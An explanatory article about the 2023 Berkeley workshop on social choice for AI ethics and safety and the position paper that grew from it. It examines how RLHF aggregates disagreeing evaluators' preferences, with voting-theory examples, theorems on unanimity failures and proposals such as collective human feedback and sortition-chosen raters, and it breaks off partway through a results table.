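# The 2023 Berkeley workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety

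## What was the workshop, and who took part?

Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023, or SC4AI'23, was a three-day workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, on 6–8 December 2023. It brought together researchers who study voting and researchers who train AI systems to discuss how developers should train a system when the people giving feedback on it disagree. The organisers were Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research; and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley. They list 27 participants, including themselves, on SC4AI's *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023* page. Seven months later, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the case for using voting theory in AI training to the wider machine-learning field in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment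 in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that is the workshop's best-known result. The workshop was the first in a series that SC4AI continued through a meeting in Paris in February 2026.

The problem behind the workshop arises when companies train chatbots on human feedback. People compare a chatbot's answers and pick the better one, and the company uses their choices to adjust it. These people disagree about things like politics, tact and how cautious an answer should be, but the company releases one model. Training turns their conflicting judgements into a single pattern of behaviour, whether or not anybody chose the method. Social choice theory, which grew up around elections and committees, studies methods for turning many people's preferences or judgements into one collective decision. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, a talk abstract written a month after the workshop,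 Conitzer asked which humans get to provide the feedback and how to weigh them against each other when they conflict, and called this "a natural question for the field of social choice".

### Money and records

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a gift of $26,000 to UC Berkeley for the meeting. The money also let Heitzig attend three machine-learning conferences. The grant description covers both AI alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) and "AI as a tool for democracy", but the position paper is almost entirely about alignment. The paper's acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy with making the workshop possible and list three other supporters: the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public; the C3.ai Digital Transformations Institute; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group on AI safety.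 Holliday is an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and sits on the Kavli Center's steering committee.

The public record of the three days is thin, and it does not show who gave which talk or who disagreed with whom. The organisers' page lists the date, the place and the participants' names, but no affiliations, talks or timetable. In his abstract, Conitzer invited interested readers to write in for a workshop "report". The other sources are the position paper, one participant's published recollection, and a mailing list on which members of the group kept writing to each other.

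### The participants

Since the organisers published names only, the grouping below rests on each person's research. Several people could sit in two rows.

| Field | Participants |
|---|---|
| Voting theory, economics and political science | Ben Armstrong, Simina Brânzei, Vincent Conitzer, Paul Gölz, Jobst Heitzig, Elizabeth Maggie Penn, Marcus Pivato, Mahendra Prasad, Manon Revel, Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin, William Zwicker |
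| Philosophy and logic | Wesley Holliday, Dominic Hughes, Thomas Icard, Adriano Mannino, Milan Mossé, Eric Pacuit, Snow Zhang |
| Machine learning and AI safety | Rachel Freedman, Nika Haghtalab, Jacob Hilton, Nathan Lambert, Linda Linsefors, Hailey Schoelkopf |
| AI companies | Anca Dragan, MH Tessler |
| Public-input projects | Saffron Huang |

Voting theorists formed the largest group. Two of them, Gölz and Schmidt-Kraepelin, were already in Berkeley that autumn as fellows at the mathematics institute SLMath (formerly MSRI), according to its fall 2023 newsletter. Gölz designs algorithms that organisers around the world use to select the members of citizens' assemblies. Schmidt-Kraepelin works on proportional representation and planned to study how ballot design affects the result. The two had spoken together in SLMath's *Social Choice Seminar* (2023) in September.

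Revel was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Manon Revel* page, she led a research programme on AI and democracy. Revel's *Academic CV* lists several papers on liquid democracy, in which voters may hand their vote to someone they trust. Pivato studies when a group of voters is likely to get a factual question right. In a January 2024 message, *Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms (SCaLA-24) at AAMAS 2024* (Pivato, 2024), Pivato listed an affiliation with Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. Armstrong helped organise the workshop advertised in that message. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Social Choice and Machine Learning*, written as a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, Armstrong had described a neural network that acts as a voting rule and that its designer can train to satisfy a chosen set of axioms. Zwicker,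 a mathematician, replied in February 2024 to Heitzig (2024), *Short-notice funding opportunity, deadline Sunday*, listing affiliations with Istanbul Bilgi University and, as an emeritus professor, Union College in New York State.

Two of the philosophers, Holliday and Pacuit, had published theorems on voting together, including in a study of strategic voters who do not know which voting method will be used. Pacuit, who teaches at the University of Maryland, also wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on voting methods. Mossé was a doctoral student in philosophy at Berkeley.

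On the machine-learning side, Hilton had co-written OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which set the pattern for using human feedback in chatbots. Freedman, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had contributed to a 2023 survey of that method's failings. Schoelkopf was at EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models. Dragan, a Berkeley professor, moved into a senior role at Google around this time, and by the spring of 2024 a fellow participant described her as "at Gemini", Google's family of models. Tessler had co-written a 2022 paper on training a language model to find statements that people with opposed views could all accept. Heitzig (2024), in *Anca Dragan podcast mentioning SC4AI*, later asked on the mailing list whether someone from Dragan's team would come to the next meeting. Dragan was not sure that anyone would, but she named "MH", "Michiel"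 and one other colleague as people who might, and noted that the organisers had invited the first two the time before. Michiel is presumably Michiel Bakker, the first author of Tessler's 2022 paper, who is not among the 27.

Huang brought experience of consulting the public. She signed a January 2024 reply to Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, as co-director of the Collective Intelligence Project. That organisation had worked with Anthropic in 2023 on an experiment in which about a thousand Americans helped write the principles for a language model.

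### What one participant had not known

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, is the only participant to have published an account of attending. *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* appeared in his newsletter, Interconnects, in 2024. He accepted the invitation because he wanted to talk to some of the scientists attending, such as Dragan and Schoelkopf from his own field, not because he was drawn to social choice theory. He wrote that he "had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" devoted to problems he was working on, and he came away "totally humbled" at how much he was missing.

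Lambert had by then written a paper on the history and risks of human feedback, so he knew the problem but was new to the literature on it. He gives a modest example of what changed. Engineers who collect several people's labels for one answer must combine them somehow, and they tend to treat this as a detail of data processing, while a voting theorist sees a choice among rules with known properties. The lesson seems to have lasted. In June 2025, in the thread *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, begun by Smith (2025), Lambert told the mailing list that he had tried to put ideas "relevant to the founding of this group" into his own textbook.

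His account is only one person's, but it fits what the organisers believed about the two fields. Computer scientists had been running a workshop on computational social choice every two years since 2006, but *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the position paper, says that few of them had connected the field to the alignment of modern AI systems. There were exceptions. Prasad had published a book chapter on social choice and the alignment problem in 2018, and Freedman and Conitzer had worked together on a 2020 study that asked members of the public which patients should have priority for a kidney and used the answers to adjust a matching algorithm.

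### How human feedback trains a model

Most of the position paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper described RLHF in 2024 as the main strategy that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to align their language models. The process has three steps and starts from a model that has learned to predict text.

First, the developer collects comparisons. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a human evaluator picks the better one. Some developers have evaluators rank several responses at once, which is more efficient because a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons.

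Second, the developer fits a reward model. This is a separate model, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score. Evaluators never supply that number, so the developer has to infer it from their choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

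P(an evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these chances. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible.

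In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers normally add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model, because a language model trained only to score well tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

The formula in the second step has no symbol for the evaluator, so each response gets a single score that everyone is supposed to share. When two evaluators choose differently, the model counts the difference as random error around a common opinion, even if each would give the same answer every time. Conitzer and colleagues call the outcome "a rather intransparent form of preference aggregation" because the fitting procedure merges people's views by a rule that nobody wrote down.

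Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. A language model applies these principles when it criticises responses and judges which of two is better. People can still disagree about who should write the list, and Anthropic's researchers said they had put together their first one "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

### Aggregation rules and Arrow's theorem

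An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several people's rankings or ratings into one collective ranking, rating or choice. Majority vote between two options is the familiar case, and with two options there is little to argue about. With three, reasonable rules come apart. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
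|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff, which several countries use in elections, eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice. C has the fewest, with six, so it is eliminated. Four of its ballots go to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.

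A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), a majority prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a majority prefers C to A (15 to 8). These majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs disregards the one with the smallest margin, A over B, and B wins. The three rules have each picked a different winner from the same ballots.

It would be convenient if one rule were simply correct. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that stands in the way. Arrow asked for a rule that takes in everyone's ranking and returns a collective one, under conditions that look mild:

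- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and is consistent: if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C. Majority voting on the ballots above fails here.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking. This is unanimity, or the Pareto condition.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B. Opinions about C make no difference. The name for this is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

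Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules meeting all four conditions are dictatorships. In a dictatorship, one particular person's strict preferences become the collective ranking, whatever everybody else thinks.

Voting methods usually give up the independence condition, and the 23 ballots show how. If every voter moves A to the bottom and changes nothing else, each voter still ranks B and C in the same order. But the Borda count, which had C ahead of B by one point, now puts B ahead by 36 points to 33. Conitzer and colleagues take seventy years' work on the theorem to show that anyone merging rankings must relax independence to escape dictatorship or something close to it. Relaxing it makes many rules available, each with its own faults.

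Arrow's theorem is less bleak than its reputation. It rules out a perfect rule for merging rankings but leaves open whether some imperfect rules are better than others, and much of social choice theory since has compared them. The theorem also applies only to rankings. Its proof doesn't apply if people can report how strongly they prefer an option and those strengths can be compared between people. RLHF doesn't fit neatly into either case, because evaluators supply comparisons but the reward model returns numerical scores.

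### From the meeting to the paper

The position paper first appeared as a preprint in April 2024 under the title *Social Choice for AI Alignment: Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A June revision gave it its current title, which states the paper's thesis rather than just its topic. The revision also added references to two papers by other groups, from April and May, that connect voting theory and RLHF. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024 as one of the conference's position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new experiments.

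The paper has twelve authors, listed alphabetically, so Conitzer's first position does not indicate who contributed most. Nine were at the workshop: Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig, Holliday, Lambert, Mossé, Pacuit, Schoelkopf and Zwicker. The other three, Bob Jacobs, Stuart Russell and Emanuel Tewolde, are not on the participant list. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

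Eighteen participants, including Dragan, Tessler and Huang, did not co-author the paper. No author worked at any of the four companies that the paper names as users of RLHF. The authors say that the paper "grew out of the workshop" and thank everyone who came, but they don't claim to speak for all the participants.

Not all of its ideas started in Berkeley. The name of its main proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, was in use more than four months before the workshop. The programme for a one-day meeting at TU Berlin (2023) on 27 July lists a report by Heitzig on a "toy experiment" of that name, held at a summer school on computational social choice in Amsterdam.

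## What does RLHF do when evaluators disagree?

When evaluators disagree, fitting one reward model to their choices amounts to holding an election among the responses. Conitzer and colleagues' central criticism is that developers hold this election without choosing a voting rule. The model's scores still follow a voting rule, which in the simplest case is the Borda count.

### The hidden Borda count

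The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in December 2023, the month of the workshop. It concerns the responses to a single prompt and holds under four conditions:

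- For every pair of responses, the developer knows what share of the population prefers each one.
- Both responses in a comparison come from the same random source.
- The reward model can give a response any score without affecting the others.
- The best-fitting scores are finite. A response that wins every comparison breaks this condition, because raising its score always improves the fit.

Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The Borda score of y is its win rate, the average of p(y, z) over a randomly drawn rival z. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, ranking responses by this score gives the same order as counting points on ballots.

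Training looks for the scores r that minimise a loss, which is large when the evaluators' actual choices are improbable under the Bradley–Terry model. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, that derivative is proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the predicted chance of winning with a lead of t points. Setting it to zero gives

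average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

The fitted scores therefore make each response's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe real evaluators correctly.

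A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the pairwise comparisons on Conitzer and colleagues' 23 ballots gives C a score of about 0.12, B 0.06 and A −0.17, which is the Borda order. The model estimates that 49% of people prefer B to C, but 13 of the 23 voters (57%) do. It also estimates that 44% prefer A to B, but 12 voters (52%) do. The majorities form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one. Instant runoff (A, B, C) and ranked pairs (B, C, A) each contradict one, while the reward model (C, B, A) contradicts two.

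Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead into a large one. In an idealised version, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × score). A larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. If B and C start out equally likely, C ends up about 1.8 times as likely as B when β is 10, and about 18 times as likely when β is 50.

The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and the rest detest, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. A developer could defend choosing this rule, but few know they have chosen it. Many also change the rule by accident. Halpern and colleagues report that prominent projects often reduce the evaluators' labels for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting a model. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many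 pairwise majorities they win. On the 23 ballots, each option wins one pairwise majority, so this routine data cleaning turns a win for C into a three-way tie.

### Near-copies of a response

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to clones, which are options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Clones are rare in elections but very common in a language model's output, because the model can word the same answer in many ways.

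Suppose six of ten evaluators prefer response X to response Y and the other four prefer Y to X, so X wins. Now add Y′, a slightly worse copy of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X gets two points from each of its six supporters, for a total of 12. Y gets one point from each of those six and two from each of the other four, for a total of 14. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

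Adding copies of a response can also lower its rank. Suppose the 23 voters see three wordings of C instead of one and split evenly over which wording is best. B gets 11 points against A and 13 against each version of C, for a total of 50. Each version of C gets 15 points against A, 10 against B and about 23 against the other two versions, for a total of 48. B overtakes C because the sampling happened to produce more responses that B beats.

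In a 2025 paper, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved that standard Bradley–Terry training has this weakness and proposed a remedy. They ask that a near-duplicate should get almost the same score as the original and leave all other scores almost unchanged. Their method places the responses in a space where distance measures dissimilarity. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the set, so responses in a crowd get little weight. As Halpern and colleagues present it, training then minimises

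−Σ w(y) w(z) p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of different responses. The second term, with λ above zero, keeps the scores from growing without limit. If the three versions of C share the weight that C had alone, the scores return almost exactly to their earlier values and C ranks first again.

The developer still has to decide what counts as close, since the weights depend on the space and the measure of distance. The guarantee also requires preferences to change smoothly with distance, so evaluators cannot all prefer one of two nearly identical responses. The X and Y example breaks that condition, and Y still finishes narrowly ahead if X has half the weight and Y and Y′ share the other half. A missing "not" could also break the condition in practice, because it barely changes the wording of an answer but can ruin it.

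### Strategic ratings and contradictory majorities

Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their views. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule has this problem in some situations. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three evaluators rate a response from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, with a mean of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to their honest rating. The median is 6 either way. If evaluators only want the result to be closer to their own honest rating, none of them can gain by misreporting when the median is used. But RLHF usually collects comparisons rather than ratings, so a developer cannot simply switch to medians.

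Evaluators can also manipulate comparisons. On the 23 ballots, nine voters rank B first and C second, and C wins. If two of the nine dishonestly move C below A, B wins with a Borda score of 24, against 23 for C and 22 for A. If all nine do this, A, their last choice, wins with 29 points. The strategy requires coordination and a good idea of how everyone else will vote, and evaluators who label responses separately have neither.

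Even sincere judgements can combine into nonsense. Suppose a chatbot should give an answer if and only if the answer is both safe and helpful, and three evaluators judge one answer as follows:

| Evaluator | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements contradict each other, even though each evaluator's are consistent. A developer who collects separate labels for safety and helpfulness would release the answer, and one who asks for an overall verdict would withhold it. Conitzer and colleagues use the case to answer the worry that feedback from a wider group will make a system erratic. They say that social choice theory has tools for such contradictions, such as choosing the consistent set of judgements closest to what people reported. If closeness means the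 fewest disagreements, that method doesn't settle this case, because the three evaluators' own sets of judgements tie for closest.

### Do results about elections apply to RLHF?

The main technical objection is that RLHF is not much like an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out the differences in a paper that appeared in the same month as the position paper's first version:

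| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Endless prompts and responses, of which evaluators see a sample |
| Input | Typically a full ranking from every voter | A few comparisons from each evaluator, who may not represent the public |
| Output | One winner or a few | A score for any response, including ones nobody has rated |
| Test of success | Axioms, or the benefit voters get from the winner | How well the scores work on new prompts and responses |

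They conclude that developers cannot apply the classical theorems as they stand. Some axioms, such as the rule that an option ranked first by a majority must win, lose their meaning because RLHF does not look for a single winner. Others need restating. For example, their version of unanimity covers people and responses the developer never sampled. If everyone in the population would score one response above another by more than some margin, the reward model must do so too.

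Dai and Fleisig also think strategic voting is less pressing in RLHF, where there are so many options and the output is a scoring function. They cite work on a simpler kind of learning system, in which about 10% of evaluators would have to coordinate to change the result substantially. Poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are probably more common problems. This seems right for paid evaluators with no stake in the outcome, but it is easy to imagine 10% of evaluators coordinating when a system invites public feedback on a contested subject.

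None of this means that Dai and Fleisig oppose the position paper. They divide the task into generalising from known preferences to new responses and deciding how to combine conflicting preferences, and they say that RLHF research has dealt almost entirely with the first. They also cite the political theorist David Miller's argument that the Borda count often works well but key moral decisions may call for majority rule.

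The objection does restrict what the Borda theorem can prove. Developers have comparisons for only a tiny fraction of pairs, and a reward model cannot score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Actual training at best approaches the limit that the theorem describes. Whether this weakens the case for social choice theory depends on how RLHF behaves away from that limit, where the results are worse.

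### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

Under the theorem's conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit at least respects unanimity, because the Borda count does. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee can fail once the reward model has to generalise. They started work in September 2023, three months before the workshop, and none of them attended it.

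A linear reward model represents each response as a list of numbers (its features) and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Developers can build one by removing the last layer of a language model, freezing the rest and training one new layer on top. Even if every evaluator ranks every response, and each evaluator's ranking fits a linear formula, the trained model can rank response c above response c′ when every evaluator prefers c′.

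The proof starts with three responses that have two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c and everyone else ranks them c, b, a. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts all its weight on the first feature, which spaces the three scores evenly in the majority's order. The proof then adds a near-copy of each response. The copy of c, called c′, has slightly less of the first feature and, by an even smaller amount, more of the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the minority because it dislikes the first feature and the majority because it cares far more about the second feature than the first. But c and c′ are so close that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the disputed comparisons still determine the weights. The model therefore scores by the first feature and ranks c′ below c.

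Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a small error in the published proof. The weights it gives for the majority, (1, 1), would rank c above c′. Putting enough weight on the second feature corrects the error, and the theorem still holds.

The failure affects every loss function in a broad class that includes the usual ones, not just the Bradley–Terry formula. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear method that uses only the majority's preference on each pair must also sometimes violate unanimity. They offer an alternative based on the Copeland rule. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear model can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most pairwise majorities. They call their results theoretical and do not claim that the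 method trains better chatbots.

The practical importance of this is less clear. The linear model doesn't cover training the whole network, which developers often do instead of freezing most of it. Unanimity is also rare when there are many evaluators. Halpern and colleagues reply that a method that can ignore unanimous agreement fails a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets.

### Larger models, better data and slack

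Making the reward model more flexible doesn't remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitably bounded parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots. Their counterexamples grow with the model, from 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They prove that no fixed model size is safe for every dataset, but this doesn't rule out failures becoming rarer as models grow.

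Hollender and Kraiczy also explain why the failure happens. When evaluators disagree, training penalizes large score differences, because each one makes some evaluator's choice very improbable under the model. This limits the size of the model's weights. Comparisons that occur often, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence on how training sets the weights within that limit, so a unanimous preference between two similar responses can be overridden.

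They suggest treating written principles as the voters, as a developer might in Constitutional AI. This answers the point that unanimous agreement is rare, since three principles will often agree where a thousand people would not. A violation would then mean that a less helpful and more toxic response gets the higher score.

They propose changing the data. They proved that, for linear models, training preserves unanimous preferences, even on comparisons nobody made, if the differences between compared responses are equally long and spread evenly in all directions. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Covering all directions is harder and might require new comparisons. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

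In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues took the data as given and changed the model. Their method adds a separate correction, or slack, to each response's linear score and finds the smallest total slack that satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency. New responses have no slack, so a developer can score them using only the linear part. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for pairs it gets wrong.

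They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground that the workshop participant MH Tessler helped to build. In each case five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a question. Using 500 questions at a time, Nasipuri and colleagues counted how often the linear scores reversed a preference:

| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley–Terry | Second slack method |
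|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority, not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Standard training thus reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, so the failure that Ge and colleagues constructed by hand also occurs in real data, though not often. The two methods differ much more on majority preferences, which the new method targets directly and the Bradley–Terry fit does not. The researchers measured all these rates on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the rates don't show how either model would do on new responses, which is the test Dai and Fleisig put first.

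## What did the position paper propose, and does it answer its critics?

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to replace the hidden vote with an aggregation rule that they choose openly and apply either during training or when the system answers a user. Their paper sketches several ways to do this but reports no experiments, so the evidence comes from other papers, some by workshop participants and some by people with no link to the workshop. Before using any of these methods, a developer has to decide what the options are, who votes and what a ballot looks like.

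### What people vote on

In principle the options could be all possible settings of a network's parameters, but no voter could compare those. In RLHF, evaluators usually see a few responses to one prompt.

A voting rule can return a probability for each response instead of a single winner, which suits language models because they already choose their words partly at random. On a controversial question, any fixed answer will leave out some considerations on one side. In the example with 23 ballots, each option loses to another by a majority. A beats B by one vote and loses to C by seven. If the system gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, this lottery's average margin against A is (7 × (−1) + 1 × 7) / 11 = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a theorem from game theory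 to show that there is always a lottery no rival can beat on average, even when majorities form a cycle. A drawback is that two users with the same question may get different answers, and neither sees the other's.

A system that shows several answers at once avoids this. Multi-winner rules, which social choice theorists study for electing committees, would pick perhaps three responses for the system to merge into a list of typical answers. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had done something similar in *Generative Social Choice*, three months before the workshop, which Gölz attended. They proved that their process selects a proportionally representative set of statements if a language model can accurately answer certain questions about people's opinions. They then tested how well a model could answer such questions, and used the process to summarise opinions from a survey on abortion policy.

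### Who votes, and with what ballot

Developers have often recruited evaluators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, so the feedback reflects the views of whoever works there. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, letting the affected population elect its evaluators, or letting people delegate their feedback to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need somebody to represent them.

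Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested choosing raters by lottery. They drew a panel of 145 from the raters in PRISM, a dataset that records people's demographic details and their ratings of chatbot answers. The panel matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, to within 10% of each target. One version of their method trains only on the panel's judgements, while the other uses all the raters and weights each one by their chance of selection. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them against 75 principles that a representative US panel had supplied. The panel version came first and the weighted version beat unweighted training under all six methods of ranking the models. The differences grew with model size.

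Better representation may not explain all of this. Averaged over many lotteries, the panel version has the same training objective as the weighted version, yet the panel version did better. The one panel the researchers drew may have been a lucky draw, or repeated passes over a smaller dataset may have helped. The panel also included people from outside the United States, because they matched US proportions without filtering by location.

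Conitzer and colleagues want a ballot that is natural to fill in, informative about a person's values and usable in training. Written comments are natural and informative but hard to train on. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy for people and machines but would reveal nothing about values. They suggest letting evaluators choose among comparisons, approvals, rough ratings ("between 7 and 9") and free text. One model would then convert each person's input into numerical ratings, using the prompt, the responses and the person's characteristics as context. A second model, trained on those ratings, would predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response.

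### Merging rankings before the reward model

The position paper's main proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), comes in two forms. The simpler one adds a vote to the usual process:

1. The language model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A jury ranks them, where basic RLHF would ask one evaluator.
3. A stated aggregation rule merges the jury's rankings into one collective ranking.
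4. The developer fits the reward model to the collective ranking and continues with reinforcement learning as before.

If the 23 voters were the jury, choosing ranked pairs over the Borda count would train the reward model to score B highest instead of C. The developer could choose a rule whose result does not change when clones of an option are added, and could defend that choice in public. Developers who take the majority of several evaluators' labels already use a crude version of this scheme.

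The scheme has drawbacks. A jury of 23 needs 23 rankings per prompt, where basic RLHF needs one. The collective ranking also omits the margin of the vote, so the reward model is trained the same way on a 12–11 majority as on a unanimous preference. And because the vote happens before fitting, the fitting procedure still determines which parts of the collective ranking the reward model gets wrong if it isn't flexible enough to reproduce them all. The failures that Ge and colleagues found could therefore return.

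### Combining predicted ratings

The second form of RLCHF replaces the jury with predictions. The developer trains a model ψ that takes a prompt x, a person's characteristics f and a response y, and returns the rating that such a person would probably give. The developer then draws up N sets of characteristics that together represent the affected population. A welfare function W combines the predicted ratings into the score used for reinforcement learning:

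score(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who pads expense claims, and the population consists of an accountant aged 60, a manager aged 45 and a shop worker aged 25. With invented ratings out of 10, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | Accountant | Manager | Shop worker | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report it now | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
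| Talk to the colleague first | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Decline to advise | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Training favours reporting the colleague if W is the mean, but talking first if W is the minimum, which protects whoever is worst served. The predictions are the same either way, so the developer's choice of W determines the advice.

Both functions treat a point as worth the same to everyone. If each point mattered more than twice as much to the shop worker as to the others, talking first would win on the mean as well. Ratings inferred from comparisons don't establish that points are worth the same to everyone. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, notes that in a Bradley–Terry model the size of a person's scores reflects how consistently they choose. A plain average of these scores would therefore give more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more.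 The minimum also needs a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, worked out much of the mathematics for a very similar scheme. Their paper is dated 30 April 2024, the same month as the position paper's first version, and none of them was at the workshop. They describe each person's reward as a set of personal weights on a few features that everyone shares. With 4,096 raw features, 10 shared ones and 1,000 people, a linear version has about 51,000 numbers to learn, against 4.1 million if each person had a separate model. Everyone's comparisons help to identify the shared features, so each person needs to supply only enough data to estimate ten weights. Park and colleagues then merge the individual models using a family of rules that satisfy six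 axioms, and prove how the error shrinks as data accumulate. These guarantees assume that people's rewards have the shared form and that their weights vary enough to reveal the shared features.

They also consider a ballot on which evaluators assign a probability to each possible answer. To discourage exaggeration, they design charges that make honest reporting each evaluator's best strategy. This works if evaluators weigh the charge against how far the collective opinion ends up from their own, which is easier to arrange with paid staff than with the public.

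### Voting at the moment of answering

Conitzer and colleagues also describe simulated collective decisions, in which predicted ratings serve as votes and a rule picks the winning response. The developer can use the winning responses for supervised training, without reinforcement learning. More radically, the system can hold a vote each time a user asks something. It writes many candidate answers, predicts how a representative set of people would judge them, and returns the winner.

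Freedman, who co-wrote the position paper, built a small version of the second design. Her simulated jurors come from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and each weighs six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. She set the typical weights by hand. From 20 comparisons per juror, her method recovered weights that ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs correctly on new questions. She then drew 200 juries of 30 and had each vote on answers to three questions. With jurors from all three centuries, these responses won most often (the percentages are shares of the 200 juries):

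| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | No. 6 (55%) | No. 6 (67%) | No. 8 (66%) | No. 8 (66%) |
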